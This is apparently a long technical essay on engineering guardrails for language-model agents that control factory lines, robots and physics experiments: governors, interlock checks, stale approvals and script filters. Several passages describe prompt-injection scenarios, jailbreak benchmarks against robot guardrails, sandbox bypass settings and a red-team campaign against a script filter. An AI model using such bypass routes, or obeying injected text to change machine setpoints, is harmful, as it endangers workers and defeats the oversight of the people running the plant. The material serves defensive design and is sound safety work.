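An agent that changes settings also needs a way to send commands in, and a diode can't provide it. The plant has to add a separate channel, which the diode's guarantee doesn't cover, but it can restrict that channel tightly. A computer on the control side can collect requests from a queue in the DMZ, so that no connection starts from outside. Each request can have a fixed form, with an operation, a number and a serial number, and the computer can discard anything else.

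The agent should have no network route to engineering workstations or safety controllers. An engineering workstation can replace the PLC's program, including its limits, and a safety controller has to keep working when everything else has failed. OPSWAT's *Into the Breach* traces the 2017 Triton attack on a petrochemical plant to a misconfigured firewall that let the attackers reach the safety systems. OPSWAT sells industrial security products and so has an interest in such stories, but a firewall rule is plainly a weaker barrier than having no cable at all. CISA says that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, so an agent has little reason to contact a safety controller.

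### A layout for a filling line

For example, a bottling line might fill 12,000 half-liter bottles an hour, with a scale that weighs each bottle after filling. The agent's job is to reduce overfilling, and it may request changes only to the fill volume and the conveyor speed. The plant permits fill volumes from 500 to 510 milliliters.

| Component | May read | May write | May contact |
|---|---|---|---|
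| Agent, in a virtual machine on the office side | Copied line data and manuals | Its own work folder | The broker |
| Broker, outside the virtual machine | The agent's requests and the keys | The request queue and a log | The model service, the data copy and the queue |
| Data copy, in the DMZ | Records arriving over the diode | Its own archive | Nothing; it only answers the broker |
| Request queue, in the DMZ | Requests from the broker | Its own list | Nothing; the broker and the governor connect to it |
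| Governor, on the control network | Queued requests and the state of the line | Two setpoints in the PLC and a record of each decision | The queue, the PLC and the data recorder |
| PLC | Sensors and setpoints | Valves, pump and conveyor | The governor, the operator's screen, the data recorder and the engineering workstation |
| Data recorder | PLC values and the governor's decisions | The sending end of the diode | The PLC, the governor and the diode |
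| Engineering workstation | The PLC program | The PLC program | The PLC |
| Safety controller | Guard switches and emergency stops | Power to the drives | Its own sensors and outputs, over separate wiring |

The recorder sends the weights out over the diode, and the agent asks the broker for the last hour's data. A script in the virtual machine calculates that the bottles contain 506 milliliters on average, with little variation. The agent requests a fill volume of 502 milliliters. The broker recognizes the operation and uses its own key to put the request in the queue. The governor collects the request, checks it and writes the new volume to the PLC. If the change works, the line saves 4 milliliters per bottle, or 48 liters an hour.

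The agent learns the outcome only from the data copy, where the governor's decision and the new weights appear a little later. This is slower than a direct reply from an ordinary tool call but harder to misread, because the weights show what happened in the bottles. If the virtual machine crashes, the PLC keeps filling with the last accepted values. CISA likewise wants any process that uses AI to be able to fall back on ordinary automation or manual control.

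Suppose a sentence in a supplier's PDF gives an attacker complete control of the agent. The agent could then read the copied data and request 510 milliliters per bottle instead of 502, which would waste 96 liters an hour until someone noticed. It could not reach the PLC's program, the operator's screen or the guard switches. This worst case is tolerable on a line that bottles water, but less so for an expensive product such as perfume.

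The layout also lets the plant use a model hosted elsewhere while the machines stay offline. Even with a sandbox, though, every file the agent reads may go to the model's provider. CISA asks plants to protect network diagrams and control logic in particular, since these stay useful to an attacker for years. This agent's copy of the data needs fill weights and machine speeds, but not network diagrams.

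### Settings that give false assurance

A badly configured sandbox can be worse than none, because people relax their other precautions. Work continues normally with or without the sandbox, so nobody has a reason to check it. Anthropic learned this when test machines turned out to be connected to the internet, although its models had been told the machines were offline.

Claude Code can also run commands outside its shell sandbox in several ways. The sandbox is off until the user turns it on. If it can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless an administrator has set it to stop. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside. A person normally has to approve the retry, unless an existing rule already allows the command. Administrators can prevent all of this. The standalone version of the sandbox has safer defaults.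 It blocks the network if there is no settings file and refuses to start if the file is damaged.

An engineer can find such mistakes by having the agent attempt what the sandbox should prevent. For the filling line, the agent would try to connect to the PLC, the engineering workstation and an outside website, read a decoy password, and write outside its folder. Every attempt should fail. The agent has to run these commands itself, because a command that a person types into Claude Code usually runs outside the sandbox and so doesn't test it.

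The tests need repeating after updates. Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a project's own settings could turn the unsandboxed retry back on after the user had turned it off. Before version 2.1.284, the proxy connected to whatever address a permitted name resolved to, including the user's own computer. Both changes made the sandbox stricter, but test results from the older versions would no longer apply to the newer ones, and a future change could loosen the sandbox.

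Isolation can also fail even when everyone has configured it correctly, because the software that enforces it can have flaws.

None of these measures can establish whether a permitted command makes sense when it arrives. Suppose the line switches to 330-milliliter bottles while a request for 502 milliliters is waiting in the queue. The request came from the right agent through the right channel, and the amount is within the permitted range. Unless the governor also checks which bottles are on the line, the filler will dispense 172 milliliters too much for each bottle.

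## Checking each command against the state of the machine

An outdated request like the one for 502 milliliters can be well formed and within its range, so the governor has to check it against the state of the line.

*The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) writes this check as a function A(*c*, *s*, *a*), called admission, which returns allow or deny. The command *c* is the request in its original wording, for example "set machine speed to 100 RPM". The state *s* is the machine's state at that moment. The action *a* is what the model proposes in response, in this case writing 100 to the speed variable.

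Keeping *c* and *a* separate is useful because the translation from one to the other can fail regardless of the machine's state, as it did in GPT-5's sign error on the bench PLC. Most rule-based governors check only *s* and *a*, because *c* is free text that rules can't parse reliably. They therefore can't detect a mismatch between *c* and *a*.

### What the text cannot settle

A light curtain is a row of light beams across an opening in a machine, positioned so that a hand or arm reaching in interrupts them. Suppose the machine must stand still whenever the beams are interrupted. If all other conditions are met, the command "set machine speed to 100 RPM" should be allowed when the curtain is clear and denied when it isn't.

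A judge given only the command's text receives the same input whether the curtain is clear or interrupted, so if it gives the same answer both times, it is wrong once. Answering at random doesn't help. If it says "allow" with probability *q*, it is right with probability *q* when the curtain is clear and 1 − *q* when it is interrupted. The expected number of right answers is *q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 out of two.

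This proof applies to any judge that can't see the machine, including a much better model or an experienced engineer on the telephone. Giving the judge the rulebook doesn't change the result, because the rulebook requires the curtain to be clear but doesn't contain its current state. The agent could add "the curtain is clear" to its request, but the governor is supposed to check the agent, so it can't rely on that statement. The judge can sensibly decline to answer, but then something else has to decide whether to allow the command.

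The result applies only to commands whose right answer depends on the machine's state. A request for 1,000 RPM on a machine limited to 120 RPM is wrong in every state, so a model needs only the command's text and the permitted range to refuse it. When Taukoor and colleagues gave the small model Mistral 7B the permitted ranges, it refused 32 of 35 out-of-range commands, compared with 8 without them.

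To test state-dependent commands, the researchers built 15 pairs of cases from a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. Each pair combines one command with two machine states that call for opposite answers, and a model scores only if it gets both right. The filling-station rules came from a real PLC program, and the researchers wrote the other rules. They asked four small open models each question five times and took the most frequent answer.

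| Model | Text only | Text and rules | Text, rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

The three successes without full state were luck, since the models gave different answers to the same prompt on different calls. Ordinary accuracy would have hidden these results. Given text alone, Mistral Small denied everything and scored 66% on the full set of 50 cases, while Mistral 7B allowed everything and scored 34%. Their scores differed only because the set contained more unsafe cases than safe ones.

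When shown the state, three of the models could tell the cases apart at least some of the time, while Llama still denied nearly everything. When the two states within each pair were swapped, the better models' answers mostly swapped too, so they were responding to the values. Larger current models would presumably do better in the last column, but any success in the first two columns would be luck.

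A short program that applied the rules directly scored 15 out of 15, which was almost guaranteed because the expected answers came from the same rules. The score confirms that the rules and the machine's state together contain enough information to decide on each command. It doesn't show that the rules are right for a real machine, and none of the commands ran on one. The test also supplied clean, complete and current state data, which a plant may not have.

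### The governor's check in order

Suppose the machine is running at 60 RPM and a request arrives to set it to 100. A governor could deal with it like this:

1. **Parse the request** into a fixed record with an operation, a target, a value, a unit and the time of the decision. Refuse anything with missing or unknown fields.
2. **Look up the operation** in the list of what this agent may do. If `set_speed` isn't there, refuse.
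3. **Check the range and the rate of change.** The value 100 lies between 0 and 120. If the speed may rise by at most 5 RPM per second, a jump of 40 is too fast, so the governor either refuses it or spreads it over eight seconds.
4. **Read the machine's state** from a source the agent can't write to, such as the PLC itself, and note how old each reading is.
5. **Evaluate every interlock rule** that concerns the speed. A rule that needs a missing or outdated reading counts as failed.
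6. **Decide** to allow, deny or defer. Deferring passes the request to a person or another system, for instance because a sensor is silent or the change exceeds the agent's authority.
7. **Log** the request, the readings, the version of the rules and the decision.
8. **Verify the effect** by reading the measured speed after the write.

The first three steps need no contact with the machine, so they reject malformed requests quickly. The governor can first run the rate check against the last value it accepted, but it has to repeat the check once it has a measured speed, because an operator may have changed the speed by hand in the meantime.

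Strict parsing keeps a governor from silently dropping a condition attached to a command. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) describes a governor called XAIR that rejects every field it can't enforce. If it instead ignored an unsupported fallback, such as reducing speed when conditions are poor, a conditional request would become an unconditional one. XAIR also records the release of a command separately from its effect, which stays "unknown" until the controller reports back. XAIR validated about 167 requests a second on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, so the computing load of such checks is rarely a reason to skip them.

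Refusing a command needs as much design as allowing one. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), the model receives the reason for a refusal and may try again a fixed number of times before an engineered fallback takes over. Without that limit, an agent could keep varying its request until something passed. A refusal can also have physical effects. The robot software in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) replaces a move into a forbidden zone with a command of all zeros, including the value for the gripper. Whoever writes such a rule should find out how a gripper that is holding something responds to a zero.

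Default deny is the wrong policy for stop commands, because the governor could hold back a stop when the database is down. XAIR therefore releases a stop once it has confirmed that the message is well formed. The plant's operator, not the agent, determines which actions count as stops. Where a standstill isn't safe, the command in this class should be the move to the safe state. This policy applies to supervisory stops, such as halting a station between jobs. Emergency stops still take a separate path through the safety controller.

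A stop must also cancel any earlier commands that have not yet taken effect. D'Agati and colleagues sent a restart command, delayed its final check by 40 milliseconds, and stopped the same machine at about that time. In 238 of 330 trials, the restart went through after the stop. When they made each stop invalidate all earlier commands for that machine, this happened in none of 330 trials.

### When the state changes between check and action

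Those restarts passed a check that was correct when the governor made it. Security engineers call this problem "time of check to time of use". A language model makes it worse because its processing adds a second or more before the check, and a human approval may add further delay after it. D'Agati and colleagues give the example of an agent that decides to restart a conveyor. While its proposal waits for confirmation, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. The restart command is still well formed, but carrying it out would now start the conveyor with someone's hands in it.

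How often a decision goes out of date depends mostly on how long it waits. In the event log of a job shop (a workshop that makes many different parts in small runs), under 1% of decisions were out of date after a minute, except for those made just as a machine fell idle. After an hour, the share was between 5% and 43%.

One remedy is to give each approval an expiry time. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) calculates it from how far the machine is from a limit and how fast it has been moving lately. If a tank is at 84 °C, the limit is 90 °C and the temperature has been changing by about 1.5 degrees per control step, the approval is good for 6 ÷ 1.5 = 4 steps. If each step lasts a quarter of a second, an approval that takes two seconds to arrive is eight steps old and has expired. In tests on five simulated software systems, none of them a production machine, between 3.4%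 and 24.7% of correct approvals were no longer valid after eight steps, and the expiry rule cut this to between 0% and 1.8%. The rule also assumes that the near future resembles the recent past, which isn't true when an operator presses "pause".

Checking again just before releasing a command helps less than one might expect, because the governor usually reads a copy of the machine's state, and the copy lags. D'Agati and colleagues emulated a controller that ran its program every 10 milliseconds, and paused the line shortly after a restart command had gone out. When the last check used a copy of the state, the conveyor restarted on a paused line in 567 of 1,100 trials. They timed the pauses to hit the vulnerable moment, so this rate does not estimate how often the failure would occur in a plant. When the controller made the last check itself, in the same cycle that carried out the command,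 the conveyor restarted on a paused line in none of 1,100 trials, and every valid command still went through. A software PLC showed the same pattern, though there the command changed a number in memory rather than moving a belt.

The controller can make that last check in two ways, which differ when somebody pauses the line and then resumes it. A simple interlock checks only whether the line is running now. Once the line has resumed, the command goes ahead, even though the person who cleared the jam may have left a tool on the belt. The interlock let the command through in 285 of 1,000 trials. The other way uses a counter that the PLC raises by one each time the line pauses or resumes. If the counter shows 41 when the governor reads the state, the governor sends "restart if the counter still shows 41". A pause and a resume raise the counter to 43, so the PLC rejects the command. The counter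 method let no such command through in any of the 1,000 trials.

Designers need to choose carefully which changes the counter tracks. If it rises with every change in the controller, including fast sensor readings, it can block many or even all valid commands. At 60 changes a second, 37% of valid commands failed to run, and at 300 a second, all of them failed. When the counter tracked only the line's run state, it blocked none of 800 valid commands.

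On the bottling line, the PLC could increment a counter whenever the bottle format changes and reject any fill volume sent with an old count. This works if the PLC itself holds the format. If the scheduling system holds the format and the PLC only receives a copy, that copy can be out of date, and D'Agati and colleagues offer no way to prevent this entirely. Even an up-to-date check doesn't establish whether a moving machine can still stop in time, which depends on its momentum and brakes.

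### What a perfect score covers

Written rules have worked very well within their scope. In *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026), a language model observed simulated process plants and proposed actions, and ordinary deterministic software decided whether to accept them. The software used each plant's piping and instrumentation diagram, a drawing that labels every vessel, pipe, valve and sensor with its own tag. It checked whether the tag in a proposal existed, whether the device could be actuated, whether the action agreed with the position the device takes when it fails, and what was downstream. It also compared each proposal with a list of forbidden actions for the scenario.

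In a study of 50 runs, the models proposed unsafe actions in 10% to 70% of runs, depending on the scenario. The checks caught every invalid proposal in the categories they covered, as well as all 43 proposals that Schall had deliberately made faulty.

"Covered" means that the proposal broke a rule derived from the diagram or appeared on the forbidden list. A proposal to open a valve passes if the valve exists and works and the action isn't on the list, even if opening it now would flood the next vessel. Each scenario had its own list, and all the scenarios were synthetic, so the list's author could know in advance what might go wrong. Recall, the share of bad proposals that a check catches, also ignores the good proposals it blocks, so a governor that refused everything would have perfect recall.

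The 43 successes therefore show that the program does what its author specified, which is worth confirming. They can't be extrapolated to faults outside the specification, even with a thousand more tests of the same categories.

Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, make the scope explicit. ADMITBench is a framework for testing the advice that language models give to plant operators, and it judges each proposed action against a versioned profile of one plant, written by people. An action must pass five gates, numbered T0 to T4:

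| Gate | What it asks |
|---|---|
| T0 | Is the record complete and consistent with the plant profile? |
| T1 | Does the decision rest on valid, current evidence? |
| T2 | Does the proposal address the actual hazard, or hand the decision upward? |
| T3 | Do the agent's authority and the plant's procedures permit the action? |
| T4 | Are the predicted physical consequences acceptable? |

Only actions that pass all five gates are scored and ranked by usefulness, so a good explanation can't make up for a missing permission. None of the gates uses a language model as a judge. The framework distinguishes an agent that may only advise, one that may propose corrections for a person to approve, and one that may act within a fixed envelope. "Verify", "hold" and "escalate" count as proper answers. In one of the framework's distillation-column cases, the agent must escalate because it lacks the authority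 to act directly.

The most useful idea here is to separate diagnosis from action, because a model can correctly identify a loss of cooling and still propose a step that relies on a faulty flow meter or skips part of the procedure. So far, though, ADMITBench consists of a method and two plant profiles from the same project. Misra and colleagues report no results for any model and say a pass means only that one action met one profile.

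*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) gives a first result for the ADMIT gates. It tested agents in 20 fault scenarios on a simulated acetone plant with eight control loops and eleven independent safety functions. Without an agent, 18 scenarios ended with the plant stopped. The paper compared agents whose actions went unchecked with agents whose actions were checked by a language model, by a simulation of the consequences, by the ADMIT gates, or by the gates and a simulation together. Three of the four models reduced the number of stops to between five and eight when their actions were checked.

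The differences were clearest with the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, which let the plant stop in 13 of the 20 scenarios when unchecked. The deterministic gates reduced this to 7, and the language-model judge raised it to 15. These results come from one weak model and a small set of scenarios, and *OperAItor* has two authors who both also helped write ADMITBench, so an outside replication would be welcome. Still, the judge's result is a warning that a poor check can be worse than none. A judge that blocks a helpful correction lets the fault continue until a safety function shuts the plant down.

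In four scenarios, all involving a loss of condenser cooling, no single action the researchers evaluated would have saved the run. A governor can only choose among the proposals it gets, and sometimes no good one exists.

Simulating an action before allowing it can catch dangers that a list of forbidden actions would miss, but it relies on an accurate model of the plant. *TwinGridShield* (2026), a governor for agents that operate power grids, predicts the state of the grid after each proposed action and releases the action only if every stated limit would still hold. Its safety proof requires that every request pass through the governor, that the equipment carry out only released commands, and that the prediction be exact. Network design can secure the first two conditions, but predictions for a real plant are never quite exact. *OperAItor* avoided this problem by using the same model for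 the plant and for the predictions.

### Who writes the rules

Most interlock rules come from engineers, who take them from a hazard analysis, the existing PLC program or the machine's manual. The work is slow, and a wrong rule can go unnoticed for years. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* describes a robot check with a force limit in newtons, but the code doesn't use a force measurement. It multiplies the size of the commanded movement by 15 and compares the result with the limit, after another rule has already capped the movement. The check is therefore a second speed limit, and it wouldn't protect a fragile part or a finger from too much force. An engineer could find this error by reading the code, but probably not by testing with ordinary commands.

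Language models can take over some of the drafting. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, prompted a model to act as a senior safety expert and turn the machinery safety standard ISO 13849-1 into conditions that software can evaluate. The model works only at the design stage, and engineers are supposed to verify what it produces. On the factory floor, a fixed program evaluates the result. Their main example is a minimum distance between a person and a robot:

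*d* ≥ *v*ₘₐₓ × *T*ₛₜₒₚ + *d*ₒ𝒻𝒻ₛₑₜ

Here *v*ₘₐₓ is the highest speed at which the person and the robot can approach each other, *T*ₛₜₒₚ is the time the system takes to detect the person and react, and the last term is a margin for braking, for example 1.5 times the robot's braking distance. With an approach speed of 2 meters per second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a braking distance of 0.2 meters, the required distance is 2 × 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 meters.

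This is a good division of labor, because a mistake in a draft wastes some of an engineer's time, whereas a mistake at run time could take off someone's hand. But the engineer still has to verify the draft properly. No general standard contains the braking distance of a particular robot, so someone has to measure it. The engineer should also question the formula, because half a braking distance may not be enough to allow for a person who keeps walking while the robot brakes. The procedure's automatic compliance check can't replace the engineer, because it reads the model's own output.

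RoboGuard, described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), has a language model write rules while the robot is running. The model takes three general rules, such as not physically harming anyone, and uses a constantly updated map of the robot's surroundings to turn them into specific rules for the present scene. It does not receive the user's instructions. A conventional program then checks the robot's plan against these specific rules in temporal logic, a formal language for what must always or never happen, and replaces a plan that breaks them.

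In one trial, RoboGuard correctly changed its verdict on an instruction when the robot's map changed. Someone had told a wheeled robot to find a person and collide with them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. When the camera detected a person, the model wrote a rule against driving there, and the robot kept away.

In simulation, the strongest of the prepared attacks got the robot to carry out harmful plans 92.3% of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3% of the time with it. In trials on the real robot, the rate fell from 100% to zero. An attacker with full access to RoboGuard's internal state succeeded 5.2% of the time. The second stage provably enforces the rules it receives, so the failures came from the first stage. Some occurred where the model had to infer, for example, that a hammer can be a weapon. RoboGuard also depends on an accurate map.

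*IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* accepted the work in February 2026, but RoboGuard did much worse in an independent test in October. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six guardrails on a simulated household robot, using 300 harmful instructions disguised by five methods of attack. RoboGuard never intervened in 82% of the episodes. Harm still fell from 48% of episodes to 24%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to RoboGuard sending rejected plans back for revision. That can't be the full explanation, because harm fell by 24 percentage points and RoboGuard intervened in only 18% of episodes. The original test used seven harmful behaviors, mostly about where a robot drives. A robot can do damage in more ways in a kitchen, and RoboGuard's three general rules apparently didn't cover enough of them.

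### Rules or a second model

A second model used as a judge can reject commands that no written rule forbids. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, describes systems in which a separate safety model reviews the plan without seeing the planner's context, and argues that this separation makes shared errors less likely. That is probably true compared with asking the planner to check itself, but a judge that reads the same poisoned document as the planner can be misled in the same way.

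The household benchmark allows a direct comparison, with GPT-4o as the robot's planner:

| Guardrail | How it decides | Episodes ending in harm | Safe instructions blocked | Time it adds per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.7% | | |
| AgentSpec | Written rules | 35.6% | 3.4% | Practically none |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, reading the instruction | Trained classifier | 20.1% | 2.7% | Under a second |
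| RoboSafe | Safety conditions that a model generates | 5.8% | 91.0% | 22.8 seconds |

Written rules did worst on harm in this test because the danger lies in what somebody asks for, and a trained classifier is built to spot malicious wording. Interlocks, however, have to catch commands that are dangerous because of the machine's state. When Taukoor and colleagues gave 28 such commands to Llama Guard 3, a text-only relative of the classifier in the table, it flagged none. RoboSafe's harm rate was low mainly because the robot did almost nothing.

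How often a governor blocks safe requests deserves as much attention as what it catches, because operators switch off a governor that keeps interrupting them. When Julio presented a governor on a robotics forum in *A runtime that sits between an LLM and physical actuation*, someone who measures such systems replied that they should all publish this rate. The replier's own safety check fired on about 4% of harmless episodes. For an agent that sends 2,000 commands a day, 4% would mean 80 false alarms. The same person reported that rewording an instruction had pushed a robot outside its safe limits in 44 of 50 matched pairs, although the wording never looked unsafe. That is a good reason to check the action itself, as Julio's governor does by comparing it with limits that the installer declares.

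For production machinery, the final check on a command should use rules for any limit that can be expressed in terms of positions, speeds, temperatures and guards. Rules give the same result every time, run almost instantly, and leave a log that an engineer can follow. A second model can check commands first and refuse or defer them, but it should never be able to allow a command that the rules deny. Its mistakes can then reduce production but not safety, provided that stop commands bypass it and that a refusal leaves the machine in a safe state.

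The judge may be most useful for checking whether the action matches the command, which rules can't do. If the command is "Reduce the speed by 10" and the agent raises it by 10, the agent breaks no rule about the machine, but a model given both the command and the written value has a fair chance of detecting the mismatch.

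## Checking whole programs and plans before they run

A governor that judges commands one at a time can approve every step of a harmful sequence. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that closes a gripper, waits a fixed time and raises a lift. Each command is permitted, and the order is correct. But if the gripper takes between 0.10 and 0.20 seconds to close and the program waits 0.15 seconds, the lift will sometimes rise without the part.

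A rule that the lift may rise only when the grip sensor is on would catch this, if somebody had thought to write it. Harm can also add up across channels, as when several lasers each stay within their own power limit but together put too much power into the one beam they feed. Du and colleagues also warn that parallel tool calls, which send commands at the same time, can have unpredictable consequences on real instruments.

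A governor can read the machine's state between two tool calls and refuse the next call, but it usually can't intervene between the steps of a program that an agent has written. A program inside a PLC acts every few milliseconds, and the hardware in a quantum physics laboratory times its pulses to the nanosecond. That is too fast for a governor to check each step, so most programs have to be checked before they start.

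The easiest way to avoid the problem is to let the agent run programs that people have already tested. At the Advanced Photon Source, an agent measures the quality of the injector's electron beam by calling an existing routine. It chooses the configuration, runs the magnet scan and returns the results, but it doesn't write the scan logic. Du and colleagues consider this more robust wherever a validated routine exists, and they would put any code an agent writes through the same review and release process as other production code. This approach suits a factory that makes the same thing every day but is slow for a laboratory that needs a new program every hour.

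### A filter for a trapped-ion experiment

Wang and colleagues built a faster check for such a laboratory. Their experiment at Duke University holds two ions, one of calcium and one of a calcium molecule, in an electric trap and cools them with lasers. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 writes Python scripts for ARTIQ, the control system that sets the lasers' frequencies, the voltages and the timing. The design separates the freedom to write code from the authority to execute it. Each script goes through these steps:

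1. The agent submits the script to a filter, the only program it can contact.
2. The filter screens the text for known kinds of misuse. Like any list of forbidden commands, this screen is incomplete.
3. The filter runs the script in a simulation on a separate computer, where software models replace the devices. The result is a line-by-line record of every operation the script would perform.
4. The filter compares each frequency, amplitude, voltage and pulse in the record with limits that the operator has set for that particular device.
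5. If everything is within limits, the filter issues a token for this one call with exactly these contents.
6. The filter forwards the call to the laboratory's server and uses up the token.

The token ties the check to the script that runs. Without it, a confused or prompt-injected agent could get one script approved and then send a slightly different one. Changing even one character requires running the simulation again.

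When the agent resubmits an identical script, the filter skips the simulation and issues a new token. This saves time, but the stored approval doesn't expire. If the operator tightens a limit, a script that passed under the old limit can still run until the operator cancels its approval by hand. Wang and colleagues accept this because simulating every script again after each change would take too long during routine tuning. A factory changes its limits less often, so it could discard all stored approvals whenever somebody edits a limit.

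A person decides the cases that the filter can't. For instance, if the simulation computer is unreachable, the filter blocks the script and refers it to the operator. Some sensitive actions, such as switching off the trap's field, which loses all the ions, always need a token from a person. These tokens can be reusable and stay valid across sessions until somebody revokes them. This is convenient, but a forgotten token could cause the kind of trouble PocketOS had with its token.

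Wang and colleagues are inconsistent about devices for which the operator has set no limits. They write that the filter blocks a script that uses such a device and refers it to a person, but in their table of the filter's boundaries, such devices are out of scope and their scripts pass. Anyone who copies the design should block these scripts and test that the block works.

The agent cannot use the most hazardous hardware. A valve that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber appears in the simulation's record, but the filter rejects any script that operates it. The oven that supplies the atoms has its own power supply on a separate serial link, and the agent has no interface to it. The oven is better protected than the valve, for the same reason that the sputtering machine's vacuum pumps are well protected.

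### What the agent did within its limits

The agent built a full set of calibration procedures in five stages, each starting from a short prompt and some facts about the hardware. Four stages needed no advice. In the other, which cools the ions' shared motion, the operator asked for better data and a shorter sequence, and the agent cut the cooling time from about 80 milliseconds to 19. The ions ended up close to their lowest possible energy.

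In a harder task, the agent had to cancel the magnetic noise from the 60-hertz power line. It measured the noise with the ion and sent a correcting waveform to an external generator. The simulation doesn't cover that generator, so a person had to issue a token for every call to it. With the correction, the ion kept its quantum state for about 1.5 milliseconds, whereas the signal had previously collapsed after 0.18 milliseconds.

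Here, though, the agent needed repeated help. It kept refining methods that had stopped improving and declared itself finished too early. When Wang and colleagues later put the physics questions to the same model one at a time, it answered them correctly. The filter isn't designed to catch these errors, since it checks only whether a script stays within the hardware's limits, not whether the experiment makes sense. In production, a program could likewise be safe to run and still make scrap.

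### Attacking the filter

Wang and colleagues then attacked their own filter on a second machine, at the University of Maryland, with live control hardware but no ions in the trap. They used 1,932 scripts, some written by hand and some by a language model, and about 250 further tests of the filter's internal workings.

Of the 1,932 scripts, 631 were realistic calibration scripts, and the filter approved all of them. If they were a random sample of the agent's future work, the true rate of false rejections would probably be below 0.5%. By comparison, 4% of harmless episodes set off a safety check described on the robotics forum. But the operators had configured the filter for the kinds of experiment these scripts covered, so it might well reject more scripts for a new kind of experiment.

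The filter also rejected every intended action that exceeded a configured limit, including values that a script built up gradually in a loop, which a governor that checks only the size of each step could miss. Nobody managed to use a token twice or for a different call.

The campaign revealed three general weaknesses. Screening a program's text can't catch everything it should, the simulator doesn't reproduce every feature of the devices, and submitted files could still run without review through one route. Wang and colleagues left that route open for efficiency and plan to close it. They also want to replace the list of forbidden constructs with a list of permitted ones, which would make the filter refuse unfamiliar code, including some legitimate code.

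They count some other gaps as the operator's responsibility. One is the total power of several channels that feed the same beam, which the filter limits only if an operator has written a limit for the sum. Another is the values left by the previous script, because the filter checks only the operations in the current script and treats leftover values as already checked. That is hard to accept for a production machine, because one script could leave a heater on at a permitted power and the next could close the cooling valve, which is also permitted. Together, the two scripts have the same fault as the gripper and the lift. A simulation for a factory should therefore start from the machine's actual state.

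### Programs that depend on measurements

A simulated run follows only one path through a program. In the trapped-ion simulator, the light detector always returns a count of zero. If a script branches on whether the count is above ten, the record contains only the operations for a low count. The high-count branch could set a forbidden voltage, and the comparison with the limits would miss it.

Simulating both branches works for a single yes-or-no measurement. But each further measurement can double the number of paths, so ten can produce 1,024 paths and thirty can produce more than a billion. If the program repeats a step until a measurement reaches some value, the number of paths isn't fixed.

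Wang and colleagues therefore limit automatic approval to scripts whose operations don't depend on measurements, and the text screen rejects the branches it recognizes. This restriction had little effect on their work, because a calibration sweep fixes all its settings before it reads any result. The agent adjusts the settings between runs, and each new script gets its own check, but the agent can't write code that reacts to the ion within a run.

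The restriction would be much more limiting in a factory. A sputtering recipe with fixed times and powers would satisfy it, but an ordinary PLC program reads its sensors and branches on their values in every cycle. A single simulated run can reveal a fault in such a program but can't show that the program has none.

### Approving a plan at the Advanced Light Source

The Advanced Light Source in Berkeley relies more on people. Its control system has more than 230,000 process variables, the named values through which software monitors and adjusts the machine. Losing the beam typically interrupts dozens of experiments for at least half an hour. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the facility that produces a complete plan before it calls any tool.

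The agent runs on Osprey, a platform that the Advanced Photon Source also uses. Hellert and colleagues had the agent plan before acting because an agent that decides one step at a time can drift from its goal or carry an early error forward. Such an agent also gives people few natural points to intervene before something irreversible happens. With a plan, the operator can approve, edit or reject individual steps. It is also easier for the operator to notice that step four is dangerous after step three when reading the whole plan than when approving each step separately.

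In the main demonstration, a user asked the agent in one prompt to test the insertion devices, magnets whose adjustable gap changes the light the accelerator produces. The agent had to look up each device's smallest and largest gap over the last three days, move the device between those values and back in 30 steps, and measure the beam size. It found the right variables, retrieved the history, wrote and ran the scan, and plotted the results. The measurement took about an hour. Preparing it took a few minutes, while an expert would typically need several hours, although this is an estimate for one task.

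The user sensibly took the range from recent history, which kept each magnet within settings the machine had just been using. But approving the plan didn't cover the gap values, because the agent made the plan before it looked up the history. To deal with this, the facility also requires an operator to approve every write to the control system, and operators can read the generated code before it runs. Du and colleagues go further and want each approval tied to a specific target and change, with another check just before execution.

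Osprey lets an operator switch plan approval on or off with a typed command during a session. That is reasonable for analysis that only reads data, but a plant should not let such a command change whether writes need approval.

*Status of Osprey* (Hellert, Martino and colleagues, May 2026) reports that the developers replaced their own planner with a general coding agent because a small team couldn't keep up with commercial products. They were able to keep the safeguards around it, which remain under the facilities' control, because these don't depend on how the agent plans. Software first screens the agent's code for risky patterns, and a person approves, changes or rejects the action. Osprey then checks the action against a list of permitted channels and the limits for each channel before running the code in a container with restricted network access. Seven US accelerator facilities have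 deployed this version.

Unlike the trapped-ion filter, this chain includes no trial run. According to Osprey's documentation, the software checks setpoints against the facility's limits before execution, but a value that a script calculates as it runs can't be checked until the script has produced it. The software might then refuse a setpoint at point 17 of a 30-point scan, with the magnet halfway through its range. Somebody has to decide in advance whether the magnet should stay there or return.

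### Simulate, reject and try again

In Vyas and Mercangöz's system, the model proposes an action, a digital twin (a simulation of the plant) predicts the result, and a validator checks that prediction against the plant's limits. As in the tutorial on fault-tolerant control, the model gets a fixed number of retries before a fallback is supposed to take over. Here the fallback is a conservative policy or a human operator.

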